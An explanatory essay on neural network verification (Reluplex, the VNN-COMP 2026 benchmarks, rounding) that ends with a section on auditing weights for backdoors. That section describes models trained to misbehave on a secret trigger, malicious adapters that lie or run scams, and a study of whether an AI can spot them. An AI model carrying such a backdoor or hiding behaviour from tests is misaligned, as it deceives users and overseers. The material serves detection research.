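Verification software works similarly. It first calculates bounds. If they are too wide to prove the property, it picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two, one for each state of the unit, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. The software continues until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the property, or run out of time.

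### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided ReLU unit can double the number of cases to check, so n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. The small digit classifier has 64 hidden units, so it can have up to 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 18 billion billion. In practice, many units need no split because they stay on one side of their thresholds for all the inputs being checked. In the XOR network, for example, h1 is never below its threshold because x1 + x2 can't be negative. The narrower the range of inputs, the more units need no split.

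Better software can skip many cases, but probably not in every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Here, a solution is an input that breaks the property. Checking such an input takes one forward pass, but showing that none exists may mean going through a vast number of cases.

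The logic functions at the start suggest why the problem is so hard. Units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can represent any logical formula, with one input for each variable. Checking whether any input makes the network output 1 then means checking whether any combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. This is the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem.

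Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, temporarily lets a ReLU unit's input and output values violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time and splits a unit into cases only when the corrections keep failing. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow very large, although the method has done well in practice.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, while earlier specialised tools worked only on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. These guarantees are useful because an aircraft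 can meet far more combinations of speed, distance and direction than anyone could test.

### How large a network can be

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters.

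| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for ordinary photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard it is to check. Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most units on the same side of their thresholds. The largest image generators take only five numbers as input, so a tool can divide the range of inputs into small pieces. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison but harder to check for their size, because attention multiplies activations together instead of only adding them. These transformers have only two or three layers, and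 their problems let each pixel change by 1/255 of the brightness scale, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and a user can give it any text. No tool in the competition tried to check a network like that.

Someone also has to state the property in mathematical terms. For aircraft, designers can do this with distances and angles, but nobody can write a formula for "every picture of a cat". Engineers therefore usually prove that small changes to a particular photograph won't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, because it would also hold for a network that labeled every version of the cat photograph "dog".

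One way round this is to check the output with a second network, as the competition does for its image generators. Each generator is supposed to draw a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. But a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the distance.

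Rounding, which led to the 80 answers about Feynman, also causes problems for verification. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both might count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, an input can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed setup. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

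Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stronger bound than they need. If the noisy XOR network's output only has to stay above 0.5, a proof that it stays above 0.9 leaves a margin far larger than the rounding errors. A margin of a billionth might be too small on a computer that rounds differently.

### Auditing without running the model

Someone could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a secret word, and then do something harmful. Random tests would almost never include the word, and nobody can state a property to verify that would rule out every kind of harm. Searching the weights for such a backdoor is appealing because a model that isn't running can't detect a test.

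In ordinary source code, a backdoor might be a line like `if "secret" in text: send_files()`. Anyone who finds the line learns what triggers the backdoor and what it does. Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the equivalent in weights. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run code or the models.

The main test used small, specially trained language models with 190 million parameters. The two poisoned versions produced gibberish after a certain keyword. One had poisoned examples spread throughout its training, and the other was the clean model with some poisoned training added at the end. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one and had to identify the poisoned one. It also compared pairs of adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The harmless adapters made the model talk as if to a child or sound gloomy, and the malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. The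 last column of the table gives the chance of doing at least as well by guessing.

| Problem to find | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

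Only the first and third results are good evidence that Astra can do better than chance. Even the 1 per cent figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 32 comparisons involved only four adapters and so weren't fully independent.

Astra never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the model poisoned throughout training, it found that a few rarely used tokens had trained weights, while in the clean model the same tokens still seemed to have their random starting values. It wrongly took these tokens for the trigger. Training on the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary, had probably changed their weights. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of 28 completed runs, so identifying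 it probably doesn't require much understanding of the weights.

Real audits would be harder. Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned and could compare them. Someone who downloads a model usually has no clean copy and doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Unusual weights might then be a sign of a backdoor, an odd set of training texts or nothing in particular.

A reader can also confidently describe information that the weights don't contain. When Ahmed shuffled the numbers inside an image classifier, its accuracy fell below chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 still named CIFAR-10 as the training data, with 45 per cent confidence. With intact networks, Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the ones in between, so a backdoor could easily sit in the part it skipped.

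Even a simple property of a network can take impractically long to determine from its weights, so there are also theoretical limits on what inspection can guarantee.

Inspection may work better when the auditor can also run the model. Ahmed mentions that in Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was more flattering. It could tell once it was allowed to look at their attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing text. But those patterns depend on which texts the auditor chooses, so a backdoor triggered by a secret word could still go unnoticed.
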